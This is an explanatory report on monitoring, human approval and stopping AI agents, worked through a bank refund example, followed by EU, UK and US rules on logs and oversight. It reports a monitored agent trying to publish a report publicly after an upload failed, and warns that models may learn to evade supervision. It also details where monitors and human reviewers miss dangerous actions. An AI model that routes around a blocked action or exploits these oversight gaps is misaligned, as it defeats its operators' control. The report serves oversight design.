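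The system in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) picked the step with the critical error, or one up to three steps before it, in 50.2% of runs. It picked a step within five steps of the error, before or after, in 72.8% of runs. A person looking for the fault could start from any of these steps, but software that intervenes after the critical error may be too late.

More complete logs also help. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) cites a benchmark with reported gains of up to 76.5% when reviewers had full traces, including the agents' inputs, instead of outputs alone. A bank that leaves content capture off therefore also limits how well its monitors can work.

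### The arithmetic of rare events

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms when harmful actions are rare. Suppose the bank's agents make 200,000 tool calls a day, of which 20 are harmful. The monitor catches 90% of harmful calls and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones:

true alerts = 20 × 0.90 = 18

false alerts = 199,980 × 0.01 ≈ 2,000

Only 18 of the 2,018 alerts, fewer than one in a hundred, flagged harmful calls. At two minutes each, reviewing all the alerts takes about 67 hours, more than eight people can do in an eight-hour day. If the bank has only two reviewers, they will get through 480 alerts that day and, working in random order, find about four of the 18 harmful calls.

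Catching more harmful calls would barely change the workload, because almost all of it comes from false alerts. For half the alerts to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless call in 11,000.

The bank could instead limit alerts to high-stakes actions. In Anthropic's sample of tool calls, 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, 1,600 of the bank's 200,000 calls would appear irreversible. Suppose 16 of the 20 harmful calls are among those 1,600, and the monitor is as accurate as before.

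| | All calls | Irreversible calls only |
|---|---|---|
| Calls checked | 200,000 | 1,600 |
| Harmful calls among them | 20 | 16 |
| True alerts | 18 | About 14 |
| False alerts | About 2,000 | About 16 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 0.9% | 48% |
| Review time | 67 hours | 1 hour |
| Harmful calls missed, out of 20 | 2 | About 6 |

The bank misses about four more harmful calls a day but needs only one hour of review. Two reviewers could now check every alert and find about 14 harmful calls, up from four. An agent that mostly pays refunds would take many more irreversible actions. If these actions made up 5% of calls, there would be about 100 false alerts and nearly four hours of review, which is still manageable.

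The bank would also have to define "harmful" narrowly. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) found at least one error in 67.7% of 2,790 runs by research agents. An alert for every error would give reviewers more than they could handle, even if every alert were correct.

### Three ways to involve people

The bank can require approval before every action, require it only at set checkpoints, or let the agent work while a person watches and can stop it. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) argues that agents need more than a human in the loop, and discusses auditing afterwards, monitoring in real time, and steering.

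Requiring people to approve every action gives them the most control in principle, but it also produces the most approval requests and leaves the agent idle while it waits for each answer.

IMDA suggests four triggers for checkpoints: high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and limits that users set for themselves. In one of its case studies, the software company Dayos scores each type of IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it. Its agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample biweekly. An engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix for another 30%. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

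Tencent's coding assistant, CodeBuddy, can read files freely but needs approval to edit them, and that approval lasts for one session. Users can permanently approve a type of command, but CodeBuddy can ask again if a later command of that type looks suspicious. Otherwise, approval to fetch a web page could also cover a command that fetches the page and then writes a file.

Monitoring works only if an observer has time to act on an alert. In the trace of the disputed payment, the call that paid the refund took two seconds, so an observer would have had almost no chance to stop it. If the bank held each refund for an hour before releasing it, the observer could use the same alert to prevent the payment.

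### How people use approval in practice

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system's output too readily. Alert fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from handling too many alerts or requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) offers evidence of both among users of the company's coding agent, who approved 97% of its permission requests. Most of the requests were probably safe, so the approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore also ran an experiment.

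A research vendor gave 1,053 paid professional testers a coding job in a test environment. Partway through, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests, which is consistent with alert fatigue. Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, since most testers who saw the command early also approved it.

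Anthropic's automatic classifier, which checks actions in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands. The tired human reviewers in this test caught only six that it missed, so using both would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. The testers also had no code of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. But the gap is so large that these factors probably don't account for all of it. In real sessions, users rejected only 3% of permission requests but 39% of the agent's plans. People may think harder about a plan, but they may also reject one for reasons unrelated to safety.

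The classifier makes mistakes too. According to earlier Anthropic figures quoted by Backslash Security, it blocked 0.4% of legitimate actions and missed 17% of actions that went beyond what the user intended. At 200,000 calls a day, 0.4% is about 800 wrongly blocked calls. But a wrong block usually takes less human time than a false alert, because the agent can often find another way to proceed. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

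In Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code, users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that as users gain experience, they move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed.

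This is plausible, but the study doesn't show that the interruptions prevented harm. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks that need more correction. Programmers can usually test code before releasing it, unlike a bank that has already sent a refund.

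### Better requests and better reviewers

IMDA recommends short approval requests that state the risk clearly, without long logs or raw data. The reviewer can approve or reject a simple action, but letting them edit a plan may be more useful. For a high-risk action, the organisation can require a written reason for the decision.

A short request can easily leave out the fact that matters most. "Refund £240 for suspected fraud?" encourages approval. A better request would read "Refund £240. Hotel not contacted. Customer paid the same hotel last year. Main evidence: a note from eight months ago." As with a handoff form, the harness should fill in these facts from the log where it can.

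IMDA also suggests measuring how reviewers behave. A low override rate, meaning that they rarely reject or change an agent's actions, may mean that they approve everything automatically. Very short response times may point to fatigue or automation bias. Organisations can also look for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's.

These measures are easy to misread, because a reviewer who approves 99% of refunds may be careless or may be reviewing an agent that is right 99% of the time. The bank could find out by using Anthropic's method of occasionally inserting a fake request that a careful reviewer should reject. Reviewers also need training in how agents commonly fail, and enough knowledge of the subject to judge each action.

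### Responding to an alert and stopping an agent

IMDA advises organisations to decide in advance how to respond to each type of alert. At the bank, the responses might be:

| Alert | Response |
|---|---|
| The agent looks up the same payment ten times | Add it to the weekly review |
| The agent requests a refund without contacting the hotel | Hold the refund until an analyst decides |
| Refunds go to accounts that don't belong to the customers | Stop every copy of the agent and send disputes to staff |

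The bank also has to plan for times when no reviewer is available. IMDA recommends refusing the agent's action by default in that case, and also when no approval policy covers the action.

Blocking one action may not remove the danger, because the model may try something else. In an incident at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked that attempt. Pausing the whole run after a serious alert is therefore safer than blocking a single action.

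Ending the agent loop prevents new model calls, but it does not cancel instructions that other systems have already received. To stop the refund agent properly, the bank would need to:

1. block new tool calls and withdraw the agent's credentials, including those of any sub-agents;
2. cancel scheduled jobs and automatic retries;
3. check the payment ledger for payments that are still in progress;
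4. finish or reverse each half-completed case;
5. pass the remaining cases to a fallback.

Half-completed cases need the most care. If the agent has paid a refund but not marked the dispute as settled, whoever takes over may pay it again. If the agent has marked the dispute as settled without paying, the customer may get nothing. The log should therefore show how far each case got, and staff should check the log against the ledger before doing anything else.

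Undoing an agent's mistake often requires a second action, such as asking a customer to return a refund or sending a hotel a correction. Staff would also have to look for later decisions that relied on the mistake.

The fallback could be a fixed workflow for simple disputes and a staff queue for the rest. Staff need to practice using it regularly, because IMDA warns that employees can lose basic operational knowledge as agents take over their work. If a bank hasn't handled disputes by hand for two years, it may be unable to issue refunds when it stops the agent.

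### Can human review keep up?

One problem with relying on human review is the number of people it would require. At two minutes each, checking all 200,000 calls would take more than 800 people working eight-hour days. Automated help is also immature. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that no mature infrastructure exists for monitoring agents at the volume and complexity of current deployments. In the experiment with dangerous commands, people caught fewer of them as the number of requests grew, a problem that hiring can't solve.

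One reply is that people don't need to review everything. Partnership on AI, a non-profit, argues that the need for real-time detection depends on an action's stakes, whether anyone can reverse it, and what the agent's design allows it to do. Reviewing only the 1,600 irreversible calls, without a monitor to filter them, would take the bank's staff about 53 hours a day, or seven people. With the monitor, it would take about one person. Anthropic similarly argues against requiring approval of every action, which it expects to create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

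This reply seems right about where to put people, but it depends on two assumptions. The first is that reviewers will pay more attention when requests are rare and serious. The fall from 17% to 5% suggests that fewer requests would help, but even 17% is far too low for payments, so the bank would need to test its own reviewers.

The second is that the bank can tell in advance which steps are dangerous. Saving the note about the copied card was easy to reverse, and no sensible rule would have sent it to a person for approval. It became dangerous eight months later, when an agent relied on it to make a payment. A reviewer at the payment step could have caught the mistake, but only if the approval request included the note and its date.

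## What law and regulators require

Few laws mention AI agents, so their legal duties come mainly from rules on AI systems in general, personal data, financial records and medical devices. A bank that saves the note about the copied card, the handoff summary and each approval request does so mostly by choice.

Suppose the bank is British and has a subsidiary in Dublin, so the group has to follow both UK and EU rules. The table covers those rules and three US regimes that matter to technology suppliers, brokerage firms and hospitals.

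| Regime | Defines agents? | Records | How long | Who oversees | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No | Automatic event logs | At least six months | Trained people with authority | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | No | Evidence of compliance | No longer than necessary | The organisation in charge of the data | Yes |
| UK financial rules | No | Orderly business records | Depends on the record | The firm and its senior managers | Yes |
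| US brokerage rules | No, but guidance describes them | Communications and transactions | Often three or six years | The firm's supervisors | Yes |
| US health privacy rules (HIPAA) | No | Activity in systems with patient data | Six years for required documentation | The organisation's security official | Yes |
| NIST's work on agents | Working description only | None required | None | Nobody specified | No |

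### Which agents the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission considers the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model enough to cover them, but calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary" (*How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*). According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), lawmakers deliberately left out the term "agent" so that they would not have to update the definition whenever engineers changed how they build AI.

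The strictest duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, or because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. Nannini and colleagues treat a customer-service agent that processes refunds as high-risk only if it is integrated into credit or insurance decisions. The bank's dispute agent would therefore probably fall outside the Act's logging and oversight articles, even though it can trigger a payment.

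That could change even if the agent's code stayed the same. If the agent saved a note that a customer had made a false claim, and the bank's loan software used the note to assess her creditworthiness, the agent might become part of a high-risk system. Nannini and colleagues advise providers to start by listing everything an agent can do, the data it uses, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. They argue that a general statement ruling out high-risk uses is not enough if the agent's tools make those uses easy.

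A disclosure duty already applies to the dispute agent. Since 2 August 2026, companies have had to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people are told they are dealing with AI, as the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations* (2026) explains. Nannini and colleagues think this duty extends beyond the immediate user, and that a hotel employee who receives an email from the agent should also be told that an AI system sent it.

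### The dates now in force

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. On 24 July, the EU published an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect three days later, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. The new dates, set out in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, are:

- 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as employment and access to essential services, which Annex III of the Act lists;
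- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that Annex I covers, including medical devices.

High-risk agents therefore do not yet have to meet the Act's logging and oversight requirements. Cuatrecasas adds that systems released before the relevant date have a grace period. Under the original Act, this protection ended if the system's design changed significantly, which could happen quickly to an agent whose developers often replace its model or add tools.

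Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. A company that follows an official EU standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared. The standards for logging and human oversight were still in development, so companies preparing now have to work from the Act's general wording.

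### Logs under the Act

The Act calls an organisation a provider if it develops an AI system, or has one developed, and releases it or puts it to use under its own name. A bank that builds its own agent is both provider and deployer. Most of the duties on records and oversight are in Articles 12, 14 and 26 (European Commission, *Article 12*, *Article 14* and *Article 26*) and Article 19 (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*).

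| Article | Who has the duty | Main requirement for a high-risk system |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | The system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 14 | Provider | People can effectively oversee the system while it is in use |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign competent people, monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

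Article 12 describes what the logs are for, but for most systems it doesn't list what they must contain. The logs must help people recognise when the system may present a risk or may have changed substantially, and must support monitoring after release. Article 12 sets minimum contents only for the logs of systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Those logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

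A provider of any other system has to decide which events are relevant. It could argue that a trace recording each operation without its content is enough. That argument seems weak for an agent with long-term memory, because the trace would not show that a false note had led to a harmful decision.

The dispute agent relied on a note from eight months earlier, and a log kept for only the six-month minimum would no longer show where the note came from. The Act requires a retention period appropriate to the system's purpose, so a provider whose agent uses old memories should probably keep its logs for longer.

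Articles 19 and 26 apply only to logs that the organisation controls. If an outside company runs the agent loop and deletes the session history after 30 days, the bank may have no logs left to keep. The outside company may be neither the provider nor the deployer of the high-risk system, in which case neither article requires it to keep the history. The bank would need a contract that gives it a copy of the history.

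The rules are partly different for financial institutions. Those that are providers keep these logs with the documentation that EU financial law already requires, according to the text published by the Future of Life Institute. Those that are deployers meet the Act's general duty to monitor by following financial law's rules on internal governance. The Dublin subsidiary would therefore have to consult banking rules for much of the detail.

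### Oversight under the Act

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, notice unexpected behavior, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output and override it. They must also be able to stop it "in a safe state". For a payment agent, this should mean more than ending the agent loop, since a half-completed refund could still go through.

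Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. An analyst who can flag a suspicious decision but can't pause it would probably lack the necessary authority.

Neither article requires a person to approve every action. The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. Nannini and colleagues argue that reviewing an action afterwards is insufficient if the action is irreversible and would leave an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A person would then need a chance to step in beforehand.

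One suggestion for limiting delays is to pause only the steps that depend on the action awaiting approval. For example, an agent waiting for permission to email a hotel could keep looking up past payments but could not decide the case until the hotel replied. The software would need to record which steps depend on which, and recheck the later steps once the answer arrived.

Nannini and colleagues also warn that training may have rewarded a model for evading supervision. Telling the model not to evade it may then fail, so software outside the model needs to enforce the limits. They cite the legal scholar Fink, who warns that a human overseer can become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures they could not realistically have prevented. This is a serious concern because testers in Anthropic's experiment rejected only 13.6% of dangerous commands. A bank could appoint a trained reviewer with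 full authority and still have little protection against mistakes.

### Can an agent that drifts comply?

Before releasing a high-risk system, a provider has to show that the system meets the Act's requirements, a process called conformity assessment. A later change can require a new assessment if it is a "substantial modification", meaning that the provider didn't foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* has the full definition.

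This definition works well for a software update, which has a date and a version number. Agents can also change without an update. Nannini and colleagues distinguish three cases:

- An agent chooses among documented tools or adapts within a session. If the provider anticipated and tested this, it is not a substantial modification.
- An agent's model continues to train on data from its use. If the provider did not plan for this, it may be one.
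- An agent finds new ways to combine tools, or builds up memories that gradually change how it works. This is the hardest case.

The agent in the earlier example of drift contacts hotels a little less often each week, so there is no single day on which it changes. Official EU guidance on product rules has a test for software changes, but it doesn't fit this case well because there was no update or new release. The test is whether an update altered the product's functions or performance in an unanticipated way, whether the risk changed, and whether someone then made the modified product available or put it into service.

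Nannini and colleagues argue that a provider that can't trace its agent's drift can't show that the agent is still within the limits the provider assessed, and so can't meet the requirements on accuracy, robustness, logging, oversight and monitoring after release. They conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently be placed on the EU market.

The Commission's view that existing rules cover agents does not contradict this, because a law can cover a product that cannot comply with it. But "currently" is now too strong. The paper dates from April, when the legal start date for the high-risk requirements was still August 2026. They now begin in December 2027 at the earliest. The evidence that agents drift on their own is also limited. One study the paper relies on used simulated workflows.

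Much also depends on the word "untraceable", because Nannini and colleagues themselves describe a way to make drift traceable. The provider saves versions of the agent's tools, memory and policies at set intervals, and compares the agent's behaviour with the behaviour originally assessed. If the difference exceeds a set limit, the provider follows a written procedure to decide whether the change is a substantial modification. An agent monitored this way might comply.

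It is unclear how much unexplained variation a regulator would accept. Article 12 requires traceability appropriate to the system's purpose, which does not seem to mean explaining every change. A provider could miss real changes if it sets its limit on such variation too high, or have to reassess its agent constantly if it sets the limit too low. Until there are standards for this, a cautious provider would record the reasons for its limit and restrict what the agent can save to memory.

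### Responsibility along the supply chain

An agent often combines the work of several companies. One trains the model, another supplies the harness, and a third, such as a bank, writes the instructions and connects the tools. Under the AI Act, the model's provider has its own duties, including giving documentation to companies that build on the model. The system's provider has to assess the risks of the whole agent, including any that the model's documentation doesn't mention.

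A company can become the provider of a high-risk system it did not build by putting its own name on the system or substantially modifying it. Each company in the chain therefore has to check its own status, according to Nannini and colleagues. A company that further trains someone else's model can also become a model provider if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, though few banks would do this.

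Even counting the systems can be hard. Nannini and colleagues give the example of a coordinating agent with three specialists, which could be one system or four, depending on whether the specialists are sold separately or exist only as parts of the whole. The bank's dispute and refund agents would probably be one system if the bank built both for internal use. If it bought the refund agent from another company, there might be two systems, and an investigator might need logs from both providers to follow a handoff between the agents.

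Financial firms in the EU have further duties under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. It covers technology risk, incident reporting and outside technology suppliers. The Dublin subsidiary would have to pass some of these requirements on to its agent supplier by contract.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which takes effect in December 2026, makes producers liable for damage from defective software, including AI, without proof of fault. Nannini and colleagues illustrate it with an agent whose outdated data leads a client to sell investments at a loss. This is probably a poor example, because the directive covers injury, property damage and destroyed data but not purely financial loss. The directive would matter much more to a patient injured by a medical agent.

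### Full logs and personal data

The GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, applies whenever an agent handles personal data, whether or not the agent is high-risk. It requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need and to keep it only as long as they need it. It also generally restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on people. Where such decisions are allowed, people can often ask for a human to intervene.

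On 18 February 2026 the Spanish data protection authority, the AEPD, published 71 pages of guidance on agents. Nannini and colleagues describe it as the first from an EU authority to focus on how agents are built and not just on what they produce. It has three main points for monitoring:

- The organisation that decides why and how an agent uses personal data remains responsible for it, however autonomous the agent is.
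- An agent's memory should be separated by user and by purpose, with strict retention periods and a way to erase data.
- Without human oversight, an agent should not combine untrusted input, sensitive data and autonomous action that affects people.

The dispute agent combines all three elements in the last point. It reads emails from hotels, opens customers' files and can trigger a refund. Following the guidance would mean either involving a person or removing one of the three elements, for instance by replacing hotels' free-text replies with a fixed form.

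The Dutch authority also warned in February that organisations remain fully accountable for the agents they deploy. In 2021 the French authority, the CNIL, recommended keeping computer logs in general for six months to a year in most cases, or longer where an organisation can justify it. In the UK, the Information Commissioner made enquiries and issued a call for evidence in October 2026, so its position on agents may still develop. Such guidance does not bind organisations as the law does, but it indicates how an authority is likely to enforce the law.

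These rules conflict with the advice to log everything. To explain the mistaken refund, an investigator needs the customer's message, the old note and the model's reasoning. But the bank can't know in advance which cases will go wrong, so it would have to save the same material for thousands of customers whose refunds were correct. Nannini and colleagues say that logs must make it possible to reconstruct an agent's decisions without becoming a surveillance system.

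Redaction can ease the conflict. If the bank replaced every merchant's name with the word "merchant", an investigator could not see that the customer had paid the same hotel before. Using a consistent code for each merchant or customer would preserve that connection. However, coded data still counts as personal data if the bank can link the code to a person. Automatic redaction also misses descriptions such as "the customer whose card was copied last year".

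Access limits reduce the number of people who can see the full text. Investigators would need a case number to open a customer's messages, and the bank would also have to log each access.

The bank could also delete its logs in stages. The periods below are only an example:

| Age of the log | What the bank keeps | Who can open it |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 months | Full text | Investigators with a case number |
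| 3 to 14 months | Text with names and account numbers replaced by codes | A smaller group of investigators |
| Over 14 months | Times, tools, versions and hashes | Auditors |
| Any age, if a complaint is open | Full text for that case | The investigators on the case |

The source of a stored note would need an exception as well, for as long as agents can use the note.

Deletion can also interfere with tamper-evident storage. If the hash of a log entry covers the full text, an auditor can't recompute it to check the entry once the text is gone. The bank could instead store the text separately and put only its hash in the entry, so that the entry could still be verified after the text was deleted. But someone could work out a short text, such as an account number, by hashing every possible number until one matched. To prevent this, the bank could add a secret random value to each text before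 hashing it, and delete that value along with the text.

### NIST's voluntary standards

The United States has no federal law equivalent to the EU AI Act. In February 2026 NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative. NIST is not a regulator, and companies can choose whether to follow its standards.

NIST has so far published mostly preparatory documents, including the January request for information on agent security, an analysis of the responses, and the February proposal for a project on agents' identities and permissions. None of these requires a company to keep a log or sets a retention period.

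Voluntary standards can still have legal effects. A bank can write one into a contract, and a court may consider a recognised standard when deciding whether a company took reasonable care. For now, NIST's work is more useful for identifying problems to plan for than for testing agents.

### Finance

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) set out its expectations for agents in *Our approach to Agentic AI* on 24 November 2026, applying existing rules to them. The FCA has long said it will not introduce rules specifically for AI, according to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). Its recent Mills Review doesn't recommend a separate AI regime for retail finance, according to Freeths' *FCA’s Mills Review*.

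*FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible even if another company supplies the agent. Firms should be able to show that they understand how autonomous an agent is, what risks it creates and what controls it needs, both in real time and under stress. They must also meet the existing Consumer Duty, which includes avoiding foreseeable harm to customers.

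In October, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). LawFuel reports that the examples focus on the Consumer Duty, governance and operational resilience, and advises firms to have evidence ready to show how they meet the FCA's expectations. For agents, that evidence would have to come largely from logs.

The FCA also expects firms to prepare for customers who use their own agents. A firm should work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. It should also consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports the FCA's view that agents need clear limits. According to *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (Business Quarter, 2026), consumers can approve each transaction or let an agent act within limits they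 set in advance.

Suppose a customer lets her own agent book hotels for up to £200, and it books one for £240. She tells the bank that she never authorised the payment. The bank's usual records would show the payment, but the important evidence is the £200 limit, which may exist only in the agent supplier's software. A bank that accepts payments from agents should therefore obtain and save the customer's limits with each payment.

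Under UK payment rules, customers generally have up to 13 months to report an unauthorised payment, so a bank that keeps logs for only six months could delete them before a dispute begins. The bank must usually refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, unless it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by the customer. It could hold an agent's refund for an hour while a person checks it, but couldn't leave it in a queue for a week.

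No UK rule sets a retention period specifically for agents' logs. The FCA's general rules require firms to keep orderly records detailed enough for the FCA to check their compliance. Other rules set retention periods for particular kinds of record, so the bank would have to decide which parts of an agent's trace belong to each kind.

Technology companies may need the FCA's permission to operate if their agents give financial advice, arrange credit or make payments. Albu reports that calling a business a technology provider does not remove this requirement. An agent that at first only gives information could come under regulation if its developer later adds a payment tool, so the developer needs to record when each tool became available.

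FINRA, which oversees brokerage firms in the United States, describes AI agents in its 2026 oversight report as systems that can plan, make decisions and act without predefined rules. Its concerns include agents that act without human approval, exceed their authority or take so many steps that the outcome is hard to trace. It suggests that firms consider how to track agents' actions and where to involve a person. The report creates no new duties, but FINRA's existing rules on supervision apply whatever technology a firm uses.

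US rules require brokerage firms to keep business communications for at least three years and many transaction records for six. The firms must store electronic records either in a form that nobody can alter or with an audit trail that allows the original to be recreated.

An email from an agent to a client about an order would almost certainly count as a business communication. A handoff summary is a less clear case. The rules cover internal communications about the firm's business, and a note telling another employee that the client wants to sell would normally qualify. The same note from one agent to another serves the same purpose, so a cautious firm would keep it. The model's written reasoning is harder to classify because the model doesn't send it to anyone.

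### Health care

HIPAA, the main US law on the privacy of health information, requires hospitals and many other health organisations to record and examine activity in systems that contain electronic patient data. They must also give each user a unique identifier and regularly review records such as audit logs. These rules cover an agent's access to patient files even though they don't mention agents. If an agent logs in under a doctor's name, the hospital may be unable to tell whether the doctor or the agent opened a file.

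HIPAA requires organisations to keep certain documentation for six years. It doesn't clearly say that this includes every raw log entry, but many organisations keep them for six years to be safe. An access log may meet the audit rule but still not explain an agent's decision. It could show that an agent opened a patient's file at 10:02, but not which line in the file led it to recommend a drug.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software as a device. US law exempts certain software that supports health professionals if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. An agent that treats patients without a professional's involvement does not seem to fit this exemption. The FDA can also approve a plan for future changes to a device, so that the manufacturer can make them without a new application. As with the EU's conformity assessment, this works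 for changes that the manufacturer can describe in advance, so it helps little with unexpected drift.

A regulator could also reduce human oversight in stages, as evidence about a system builds up. Suppose a pilot lets an AI system issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. The physician's role might change like this:

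| Patients | Physician's role |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before it is issued |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews decisions afterwards |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample |

The pilot limits both the system's action-space and, at first, its autonomy. Starting with full approval is sensible because it gives the physician a chance to find common faults before they affect anyone. But 100 patients are too few to reveal rare ones. If one prescription in 100 were unsuitable, there would be a 37% chance that none of the first 100 was:

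0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

By the 500th patient, the chance of having seen no unsuitable prescription would be below 1%, but for a fault that affects one patient in 5,000, it would still be about 90%. The physician would then have to find the fault through the weekly sample. If the physician checked 20 of 200 prescriptions a week, any particular bad prescription would have a one in ten chance of being checked.

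These figures assume that the physician recognises every unsuitable prescription and that the system doesn't change. If the developer replaced the model after the 500th patient, the earlier reviews would be much weaker evidence about the new version. It would be safer to return to full approval after any major change and to examine every reported side effect as well as the random sample.

### Features the rules do not name

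The binding rules mostly cover an agent's four main features under broader terms such as "events", "personal data" and "communications". The European Commission notes that tool use can help determine whether the AI Act treats a model as posing systemic risk, but the Act's logging article doesn't mention tool calls. Guidance is sometimes more specific. For example, the AEPD gives advice on memory, and FINRA describes planning.

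The EU's forthcoming standards may not close the gap. Nannini and colleagues find that the current standards programme doesn't cover agents that delegate to other agents, memory that builds up across sessions, or tools an agent discovers while running. An international standard on human oversight, still in development, also assumes a single system that gives separate outputs to a human reviewer, which doesn't describe a chain of agents well.

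In the table, "indirectly" means that a general rule may apply to a feature without naming it.

| Regime | Planning | Tools | State | Handoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Indirectly, through event logs | Named only for classifying models | Indirectly, through rules on substantial modification | Indirectly, through event logs |
| GDPR | Not named | Indirectly, if a tool uses personal data | Indirectly, if memory contains personal data | Indirectly, if agents pass on personal data |
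| UK financial rules | Not named | Indirectly, through transaction records | Not named | Not named |
| US brokerage rules | Not named | Indirectly, through transaction records | Not named | Possibly, as internal communications |
| HIPAA | Not named | Indirectly, if a tool opens patient data | Indirectly, if memory contains patient data | Not named |
| NIST's request for information (voluntary) | Named | Named | Not named | Named |
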